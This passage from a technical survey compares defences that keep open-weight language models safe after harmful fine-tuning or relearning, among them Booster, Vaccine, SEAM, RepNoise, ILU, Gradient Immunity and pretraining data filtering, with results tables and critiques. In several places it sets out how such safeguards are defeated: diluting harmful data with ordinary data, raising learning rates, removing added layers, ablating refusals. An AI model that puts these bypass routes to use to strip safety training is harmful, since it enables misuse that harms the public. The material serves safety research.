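Lengthening the window from 200 to 500 steps made little difference, but at 1,000 steps the AdvBench rate was twice as high as at 200. The main experiments used 1,000 steps, the setting that took the least compute and gave the least protection of the three. Old attack vectors may not be the only cause of the higher rate. If the total number of defence steps stayed the same, a longer window also meant the model was trained against fewer distinct attacks.

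Raising the interpolation factor $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowered the attack success rate, but a model trained with $\alpha = 1$ could produce incoherent text. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the safe loss was about the same with and without the attack vector. At higher values, it was much lower with the vector, because the model had come to depend on the attack to put its weights in the right place. Lowering $u$ below zero in the two-parameter example has the same flaw, since it prepares the model for an attack of one particular size and makes the released model worse.

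At moderate values of $\alpha$, the model seems to learn something more general than how to cancel one vector. Each cycle computes its attack from new random samples of harmful data, yet the safe loss rose more slowly during later attacks than during earlier ones, so training against earlier vectors helped against new ones. The harmful loss also stayed higher during the simulated attacks than it did with ordinary safety training, although PATCHER's objective doesn't include it. However, all the simulated attacks use the same learning rate, and PATCHER's protection weakens when an attacker uses a moderately higher one.

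### AntiDote and learned attacks

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal argue in *AntiDote* (2026) that first-order methods may underestimate the attacker because their gradients are biased. AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads the activations that a harmful prompt produces in a layer of the defended model and generates a pair of LoRA matrices for that layer. Adding their product to the layer's weights produces an attacked model in a single pass.

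Training alternates between the hypernetwork and the defender. Let $s$ be the attacked model's log-probability for a safe answer and $h$ its log-probability for a harmful one. While the defender's weights stay fixed, the hypernetwork minimises $-\log\sigma(h - s)$, which makes harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones. The hypernetwork then stays fixed while the defender minimises $-\log\sigma(s - h)$ with the harmful LoRA matrices still in place. This step updates only the defender's own rank-16 LoRA matrices.

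To preserve usefulness, AntiDote uses a separate loss that combines cross-entropy on general instructions with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions. It computes this loss after removing the harmful matrices. Sanyal and colleagues consider this separation important because the attack then does not affect the usefulness gradient. TAR likewise measures usefulness on the unattacked model.

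The hypernetwork is differentiable, so AntiDote can compute exact gradients where TAR and PATCHER use approximations, but these gradients are for an attack the hypernetwork generates in place of real fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning produces one change to the weights that has to work for every prompt, while the hypernetwork can generate a different change for each prompt, which makes it stronger than a real attacker in that respect. It is also weaker, because it can only make low-rank changes and is not guaranteed to find the changes that harmful fine-tuning would make. Its main advantage may be that it adapts as the defender improves.

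In the main experiment, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data, and used a classifier to measure the share of unsafe outputs. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was 9.8% with AntiDote and 44.2% with ordinary safety training. The table compares AntiDote with TAR and with Booster, a method that uses less compute and simulates a single harmful gradient step.

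| Model | Ordinary safety training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7% | 25.8% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.8% | 30.4% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

Booster therefore achieves most of AntiDote's improvement over ordinary safety training. AntiDote led by at most 3.7 percentage points across the ten models, and Booster was slightly ahead on Aya Expanse 8B. In another experiment, which fine-tuned models on four ordinary benchmarks with the same share of harmful data, an average of 6.3% of outputs were unsafe with AntiDote and 7.3% with Booster. After training on maths problems, Booster did better, with 6.5% compared with AntiDote's 8.8%. These results make the case for a learned attacker weaker than the comparison with ordinary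 safety training suggests.

These rankings depend heavily on the test. In the PATCHER experiments, Booster gave no protection against full fine-tuning: its AdvBench attack success rate was 57.4%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training. The PATCHER paper attributes such failures to most earlier defences being designed for LoRA and similar methods, which restrict how the weights can change. The two studies also used different models, data and judges, so AntiDote's 9.8% and PATCHER's 18.2% do not show which method is stronger.

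## Making safe behaviour stable around the trained weights

TAR and PATCHER run thousands of attack steps during training. Another family of methods uses less compute by replacing the full simulated attack with one small shift to the weights or activations, or with a penalty on a gradient. These methods are meant to keep safe behaviour stable in a region around the trained weights, so that a later change has to move the model further before the behaviour breaks.

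### Sharp and flat minima

The basic technique is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve accuracy on new data, not safety. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, SAM cut one image classifier's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

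$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

In the general objective, SAM's simulated modifications are all weight shifts of length up to $\rho$, and SAM uses the maximum loss over them instead of the average. Searching all those shifts is infeasible for a large model, so in each round of training SAM first approximates the loss as linear and takes one step uphill to estimate the worst shift.

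1. The inner step estimates the worst shift, $\delta = \rho\,\nabla L(\theta) / \lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert$.
2. The outer update computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \delta)$.

The outer update treats $\delta$ as constant even though it depends on $\theta$, which is the same kind of first-order shortcut that TAR takes. SAM therefore needs two gradient calculations per update instead of one. When Foret and colleagues included the missing terms in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

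A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows why flatness helps. Its loss, the smaller of $50w^2$ and $0.02 + 0.5(w-3)^2$, has a sharp minimum at $w = 0$ and a flat one at $w = 3$.

| Shift away from the minimum | Loss near the sharp minimum | Loss near the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 |

The sharp minimum has slightly lower loss, but with $\rho = 0.2$ SAM's objective is 2 there and 0.04 at the flat minimum, so SAM favours the flat one. To do the same damage at the flat minimum, a later change would have to move the weight by about 2, ten times as far as at the sharp one.

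The update rule also makes it hard for the weight to settle in the sharp valley. At $w = 0.05$, an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 would land on the minimum. SAM's inner step moves the weight to 0.25, where the slope is 25, and the outer update then takes it from 0.05 to −0.20. Starting at the same distance from the flat minimum, SAM moves the weight only from 3.05 to 3.0475.

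Sharpness can also distinguish the two starting points in the earlier two-parameter example, even though they behave identically. The compliance output $uv$ can reach about 0.1 within a distance of 0.1 from $(0, 1)$, but only 0.013 within the same distance of $(0, 0.1)$. However, the gradient of the safety loss is exactly zero at both points, so SAM's inner step has no direction to follow there.

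### Unlearning at a flat minimum

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied SAM to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. Unlearning usually minimises a forget loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, plus a retain loss $\ell_r$ on other text. Fan and colleagues add the worst-case shift to the forget loss only:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

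The shift represents a relearning attack, in which someone fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the forgotten material. If the attacker minimises $-\ell_f$, the first attack step is in the same direction as SAM's inner step. For a small $\rho$, the shifted loss is approximately $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert$, so SAM in effect penalises steep slopes in the forget loss.

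In the main test, Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO) alone and with several smoothing methods. NPO trains the model to disfavour the hazardous text. The attacker then trained the model for one pass on 20, 40 or 60 of the forgotten texts. The table gives forget quality.

| Method | Before attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts |
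|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 74% | 57% | 39% | 37% |
| NPO with random weight noise | 74% | 65% | 50% | 41% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 74% | 69% | 45% | 40% |
| NPO with SAM | 74% | 70% | 50% | 45% |

SAM nearly stops the smallest attack, but with 60 texts, forget quality is only 8 percentage points higher than with NPO alone. SAM helps more when the attack repeats the same texts than when it adds new ones. After three passes over the same 20 texts, forget quality was 59% with SAM and 37% without it.

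SAM helped much less with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which, much like TAR's initial safeguard, randomises activations on hazardous text. SAM raised RMU's forget quality after the 60-text attack only from 36% to 40%. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU updates three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Extending SAM's shift from layers 5–7 to layers 1–7 improved resistance, which supports that explanation.

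The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran nominally the same 60-text attack and measured 60% for RMU with SAM. Their result for RMU alone matched the earlier 36%, so the difference in the SAM results probably comes from how each group trained that version.

The radius needs tuning too. Fan and colleagues normally used $\rho = 0.01$. In a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, a radius of 0.001 did not reduce how much verbatim text an attacker recovered. A radius of 0.1 reduced it the most, but lowered the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep to 23.9, from 35.5 at the usual radius.

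### Vaccine and shifts in the activations

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, February 2024) was an early attempt to apply this idea to refusals, and it shifts activations instead of weights. Huang and colleagues measured the activations that an aligned model produces on its own safety data. Fine-tuning moved these activations further when the training data contained more harmful examples, an effect they named harmful embedding drift. Some drift is unavoidable, because changing a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ moves its output on an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. They suspect that the drift causes the loss of safety, but their main evidence is that both increase together.

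Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers while a worst-case shift disturbs every layer:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i;\, \theta, \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\lVert\nabla_{e} L\rVert}.$$

Each $x_i$ is a harmful request and $y_i$ a safe answer. Vaccine adds the shift $\epsilon_l$ to $e_l$, the output of layer $l$. The denominator is the norm of the gradient over all layers, so $\rho$ limits the combined size of the shifts. As in SAM, the first pass through the model finds the shifts and the second updates the weights.

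Vaccine had a modest effect. Huang and colleagues used it to align Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2. When 10% of the examples were harmful, a classifier rated 48.2% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. The comparison model was a weak baseline, with 48.6% of its answers unsafe even after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The group's later experiments used a much stronger baseline, which gave only 1.3% unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the rate from 33.7% to 28.3% in those experiments.

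The direction of the shift mattered. With a worst-case shift of size 5, 46.2% of answers were unsafe and sentiment accuracy was 92.8%. Random noise brought unsafe answers below 46.2% only when it was strong enough to cut accuracy to 56.4%.

Vaccine's shift is more flexible than real fine-tuning in one respect, because it can differ for every example, whereas fine-tuning must use a single $\Delta W$ for all inputs. But Vaccine finds the shift from safety data alone, so it prepares the model for the shift that most damages safe answers, which may differ from the one that training on harmful answers would cause.

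### Booster and a single harmful step

Booster uses harmful data to choose the direction. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty for how much one harmful training step would achieve:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the loss on safe answers, $h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated harmful step. The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss that this step produces. With the usual first-order approximation, the update direction is $\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda[\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')]$, where $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated step. Each update takes three gradient calculations.

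For a small $\alpha$, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h\rVert$. SAM for unlearning contains the same penalty when the forget loss is $-h$, but unlearning also raises the harmful loss, while Booster is only meant to slow its fall. Ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, but with Booster it ended at 1.74. The Booster model therefore gave harmful answers a higher probability than the ordinary model did before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of partly harmful fine-tuning, however, its harmful loss was well above the ordinary model's. Huang and colleagues had first tried to maximise the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the model collapsed into repeating a single word.

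The main tests used Llama-2-7B, with 5,000 safe answers to align it and 5,000 harmful ones to simulate harmful steps. The later fine-tuning used LoRA on sentiment data with 10% harmful examples. These examples came from BeaverTails, as did the simulation data. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for different amounts of fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
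|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

A Booster model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples is as unsafe as an ordinary model fine-tuned on 1,000, so an attacker needs about twice as much data to do the same damage. Both models had 93% sentiment accuracy after 1,000 examples.

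Booster also worked on other models, lowering the share of unsafe answers from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B. Its results varied more across fine-tuning tasks. It lowered the share from 30.7% to 7.1% after training on news classification, but only from 40.7% to 36.7% after training on general instructions. The instruction run made 100 passes over 700 examples, or about 7,000 steps, compared with 2,000 in the default sentiment run, so the poor result may be due to either the length of the run or its subject. In PATCHER's tests, Booster gave no protection against full fine-tuning, which also suggests that it works in a narrow range of settings.

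Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulation, with 5.1% of answers unsafe. With only 20, 54.0% were unsafe, a worse result than with ordinary safety training. Using all 5,000 examples gave 4.0% in this comparison but 8.3% in the main one, apparently with the same settings, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Lengthening the simulated step ruined the defence.

| Step length $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
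|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 4.7% | 8.3% | 72.4% | 78.0% |

PATCHER, by contrast, worked better with longer simulated attacks, probably because it recalculates the gradient at every step, whereas Booster takes one long step. Suppose the harmful loss is $50w^2$ and the model is at $w = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.5. A step of 0.1 reaches the minimum, and the penalty is 0.5. A step of 0.5 overshoots to −0.4, where the loss is 8, and the penalty becomes −7.5. Training would then favour weights from which one long step overshoots, although an attacker who takes small steps would still reach the minimum. Huang and colleagues blame unstable training and a poor simulation, and overshooting would produce both. They also found that the best values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ depend on the later task, which the developer does not know in advance.

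### VaccineBooster

Vaccine and Booster act on different parts of the model, so a developer can use them together. Huang and colleagues tried this in the Booster study with a smaller set of 500 safety examples. Averaged over the five amounts of fine-tuning data, the share of unsafe answers fell from 45.1% with Booster alone to 41.2% with both. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, returned to the combination in September under the name VaccineBooster. Its update direction is

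$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h),$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety loss with shifted activations, $g_h$ is the harmful gradient at the current weights, and $\tilde{g}_h$ is the harmful gradient after one simulated harmful step. In contrast to Vaccine, every layer receives a shift of the full length $\rho$.

Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 BeaverTails examples, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful ones and tested it on ten harmful prompts. Before the harmful fine-tuning, every version refused all ten. The moderation score below comes from OpenAI's content filter and is lower for safer text.

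| Version | Refusal rate after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

Ten prompts are too few to establish the trade-off that Akram and colleagues suggest, in which activation shifts make the text less harmful and the simulated step preserves refusals. The refusal rates of 50% and 20% represent five refusals and two, a difference that is not statistically significant ($p = 0.35$), and repeating the VaccineBooster run changed its refusal rate by 20 points. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the lack of an undefended model for comparison. The clearest trend is a fall in the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221 as $\rho$ rose from 0.5 to 4, although the fall was not steady and each value comes from one run.

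The choice of $\lambda$ casts further doubt on the comparison. Akram and colleagues set it to 0.001. Huang and colleagues used 5 and found that lowering it to 0.1 removed most of Booster's benefit, with 25.6% unsafe answers. At 0.001, the simulated step would hardly affect training, so the version labelled "Booster only" was probably close to ordinary safety training.

### Invariant unlearning

Knowledge removed from a model can return even when a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. Wang and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, which raised its forget quality from 36% to 68%. When they then trained the model on the school maths problems of GSM8K, forget quality averaged 41% over the course of training.

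Their remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adapts invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019 for data that come from several environments, such as medical scans from different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation splits a model into a representation $\phi$ and a predictor $w$ that uses it. It looks for a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every environment $i$:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \ell_i(w^* \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \ell_i(w \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every } i.$$

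A scanner's watermark might predict disease at one hospital but not at another. A representation that relied on the watermark would need a different predictor at each hospital, so the constraint excludes that representation.

Because solving one optimisation problem inside another is difficult, the practical version replaces the predictor with a single number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. If 1 is the best value for an environment, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to $w$ is zero, so the method penalises the square of this derivative.

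ILU treats a fine-tuning task as an environment and adds the penalty to an unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(w \circ \theta;\, D)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The dataset $D$ is normally GSM8K, which is unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. The unlearning loss can be RMU's or NPO's.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average during GSM8K fine-tuning | Maths accuracy |
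|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 68% | 41% | 42.4% |
| RMU with ILU | 68% | 64% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 52% | 47% | 40.0% |
| NPO with ILU | 56% | 57% | 40.3% |

The unlearning survives almost intact, and the model still learns maths as well as before. Wang and colleagues report similar gains on five datasets not used in the penalty, and a smaller benefit when the model is deliberately trained to relearn what was removed.

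It is much less clear why ILU works. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the model stationary under fine-tuning, but the formula demands far less. Suppose $w$ multiplies the logits $z_j$, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities $p_j$. For a correct token $y$, the derivative is then

$$\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y,$$

and the penalty is the square of its average over $D$. A model that gave every token the same logit would have a penalty of zero. It would also be useless at maths, and fine-tuning would change it a great deal. The penalty mainly keeps the model's overall level of confidence on maths problems about right, and it places no direct limit on how far the weights will move.

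The experiments with other datasets also fit poorly with the theory. Invariant risk minimisation depends on comparing environments, which requires more than one dataset. Yet GSM8K alone worked at least as well as a combination of GSM8K, news classification and commonsense reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that several datasets make the optimisation harder. They also think ILU probably smooths the loss, and they use this to explain why fine-tuning accuracy often improves. If so, ILU may protect the model for much the same reason as SAM. Using the hazardous text itself as $D$ gave weaker protection, perhaps because the penalty then rewards a good fit to text that the model should forget.

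After fine-tuning, the ILU models still responded to prompts about herpes epidemiology and mRNA vaccine development with strings of symbols or repeated words, rather than refusals. This counts as successful forgetting on a multiple-choice test, but it would frustrate anyone with an ordinary biology question. Wang and colleagues leave extending ILU to general safety alignment for future work.

### The task-vector explanation

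Wang and colleagues use task vectors to explain ILU's success. The unlearning vector $\tau_u$ runs from the original model to the unlearned one, and the fine-tuning vector $\tau_{ft}$ runs from the original model to a copy fine-tuned without unlearning. The vector $\tau_{later}$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the unlearned model. The table gives cosine similarities, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

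| Vectors | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_u$ and $\tau_{ft}$ | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| $\tau_{later}$ and $\tau_u$ | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| $\tau_{later}$ and $\tau_{ft}$ | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The main evidence is in the second row. Later fine-tuning partly reverses the unlearning from NPO, but after ILU it moves the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning vector and leaves the unlearning in place.

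This describes the outcome well but is a weak explanation of it. Cosines do not measure length. If $\tau_{later}$ were a tenth as long as $\tau_u$, a cosine of −0.41 would undo only 4% of the unlearning vector, and Wang and colleagues do not give the lengths. They also treat closeness to $\tau_{ft}$ as a sign that knowledge is returning, yet the third row is higher with ILU than without it. The −0.92 is also surprising, because unrelated directions in a space of billions of dimensions normally have a cosine near zero. It means that unlearning almost exactly reversed the effect of supposedly unrelated training. A more convincing test would remove the part of $\tau_{later}$ that opposes $\tau_u$ and check whether the knowledge stays lost.

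### How far real fine-tuning moves the weights

SAM's radius is much smaller than the distance ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights. With a radius of 0.01, a shift spread evenly over 7 billion weights changes each by at most about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The widely used Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that step has a length of about 0.8, or 80 times the radius. Full fine-tuning at this rate therefore leaves the region SAM covers almost immediately. Any protection after that depends on the loss staying flat much further out, which the objective encourages but does not guarantee.

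LoRA narrows the gap because it trains fewer weights. The adapter that Akram and colleagues used has about 25 million weights, so at their attack's learning rate, an Adam step has a length of about 0.1, the same as their simulated harmful step. This makes the simulation realistic for one step, but Booster's default test ran for 2,000 steps. Fine-tuning also recalculates its direction at every step, so its path can bend away from any straight line the developer tested.

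With a larger radius, SAM erased useful knowledge and Booster stopped working, so increasing the radius is not a simple remedy. The damage also depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. Rounding 7 billion weights to the nearest multiple of 0.001 moves the weight vector a distance of about 24, but rounding this fine usually does little harm because the errors point in no particular direction. An attack can do far more damage over a much shorter distance, so a radius that suits one kind of modification may be far too large or too small for another.

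## Making harmful retraining fail or leaving little to recover

Vaccine, Booster and SAM-based unlearning cannot stop an attacker from changing the weights substantially, so other defences are designed to make the resulting model useless to the attacker. Some change how a model responds to harmful training, so that it either learns nothing or loses its general ability. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights during pretraining, so that later fine-tuning has little to restore.

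### Representation noising

Representation noising, or RepNoise, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces inside a model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that refusal training only routes around a model's representations of harmful text, which an attacker can then put back to use. Their method minimises

$$L_{\text{use}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harm}}.$$

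Here $L_{\text{use}}$ is the loss on harmless text, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which training pushes up. The noise term $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text, so later layers could not build a harmful answer from them.

The noise term was essential to the defence. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of three learning rates, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The RepNoise model scored 0.12, the undefended model 0.73, and a version trained without the noise term 0.77. The defence depended most on changes to the early layers. Under a weaker attack, freezing roughly the first ten layers during defence training raised the score from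 0.08 to 0.73, while freezing the last twelve raised it only to 0.10.

RepNoise also resisted attacks that used types of harm the researchers had left out of the defence, as long as the examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. It failed against harmful questions from another dataset, HEx-PHI, and a defence built on harmful questions did not work against toxic text. Rosati and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise.

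### Opposing gradients in SEAM

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take up Henderson and colleagues' idea of a self-destructing model but link the harmful task to the harmless ones. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. The self-destructive loss is their cosine similarity,

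$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a(\theta) \cdot g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_a(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert g_b(\theta)\rVert}.$$

Minimising it makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. A harmful training step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, which is positive when the gradients oppose each other.

For example, a model with two weights might have an ordinary-loss gradient $g_b = (1, 0)$ and, before SEAM, a harmful-loss gradient $g_a = (0, 1)$, so their cosine is 0. A harmful step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the weights by $(0, -0.1)$, which lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. If SEAM turns the harmful gradient to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the cosine becomes −0.8 and the same attack moves the weights by $(0.08, -0.06)$. The harmful loss still falls by 0.1, but the ordinary loss rises by 0.08.

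The example also suggests a way round the defence. If an attacker adds an equal amount of ordinary data, training follows the combined gradient $g_a + g_b = (0.2, 0.6)$, and a step at the same rate lowers both losses by 0.02. The attack then runs at a fifth of its former speed but damages nothing, and only a cosine of exactly −1 between the two gradients would rule this out.

The full objective adds two terms:

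$$L(\theta) = -\log L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta).$$

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The gradient of the self-destructive term $L_{\text{sd}}$ involves second derivatives, which SEAM estimates by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how much $g_a$ and $g_b$ change. Even with this shortcut, the self-destructive term roughly triples training time.

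In one test on Llama-2-7B, the researchers trained SEAM on seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, expressed as a percentage, and general ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Attack learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
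|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strong attacks ruin the SEAM model, while the undefended model keeps a general score of at least 48.8. The weakest attack, shown in the first attacked row, is the most successful. It narrowly meets both of Wang and colleagues' conditions for a compromised model, which are harmfulness above 10 and general ability above 30. Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent, because an attacker who ruins one copy of an open model can start again from the original download with gentler settings.

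Mixing in ordinary data avoided the collapse, as the two-weight example predicts. With 20% harmful and 80% ordinary examples, general ability stayed at 50.8, but harmfulness reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Either the raised harmful loss or the partial cancellation of the gradients may explain the low harmfulness, and in both cases a longer attack might get further. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also withstood an attack with an added penalty for losing general ability. They leave for future work tests on very large models and attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's capabilities. SEAM also defends only against gradient-based training, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that refusal ablation gets past it.

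### Blocking gradients with a null-space layer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from updating the model at all. In August 2026 they proposed inserting a fixed layer after the last transformer layer. For a hidden state $h$, written as a row vector, the layer outputs

$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\,h.$$

Every term in this layer's gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^{\top}$. The developer runs harmful examples through the model, finds the directions in which none of their hidden states has a component (their common null space), and builds $W$ from those directions. For these examples $hW = 0$, so the layer's gradient is zero and no gradient reaches the earlier layers.

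The layer also rescales every hidden state, so a second layer, the inverse adapter, undoes the scaling. Suppose harmful states lie along $(1, 0)$, so $W$ keeps only the second coordinate. A safe state $(1, 0.5)$ has $hWh^{\top} = 0.25$ and comes out as $(0.25, 0.125)$. The adapter computes $yWy^{\top}$ for this output $y$, takes the cube root to recover 0.25, and divides $y$ by it.

The inverse adapter creates a difficulty for the theory because the two layers together return their input, so by the chain rule they pass gradients through unchanged. The inverse does not exist where $hW$ is exactly zero. In practice, an explicit rule blocks the gradients by setting them to zero whenever $\lVert hW\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ falls below a threshold.

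In the main experiments, harmful fine-tuning left attack success rates unchanged in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the rate stayed at 1%, compared with 74% without a defence and 62% with Booster. This follows almost entirely from the set-up. The developer chose a threshold that blocked every harmful example in a reference set, and the attacker then trained on examples from that set, so no gradient reached the transformer layers. The share of safe examples that still pass is more informative. It was 100% for the two easier datasets but 79% and 69% for BeaverTails, so honest users would lose up to a third of their training signal on similar data.

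Huang and colleagues do not consider attackers who delete, bypass or replace the two added layers. They assume a "partially protected release", in which the provider encrypts the layers or fuses them with neighbouring computation. Ordinary open-weight releases lack this protection, and a user could remove the layers without changing the model's output. The method also has limited capacity, because an exact null space exists for only tens of harmful examples. With many more, harmful and safe examples become hard to separate even approximately.

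### Filtering the pretraining data

RepNoise, SEAM and Gradient Immunity all start from a model that has already learned the harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about dual-use biology from the data before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

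The filter first flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The stronger version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability on standard benchmarks.

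To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Adding false information did not help. When the researchers mixed rewritten, incorrect biology papers into the final stage of training, the filtered models often scored higher on the biology test, perhaps because the papers still familiarised them with the subject.

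O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is a modest barrier in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost about 50 US dollars if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. Getting that dataset may be the real obstacle. The biology text came from a project that spent over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Another limit is that the models are weaker than other open models of their size and had no instruction training. The researchers also tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions on a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

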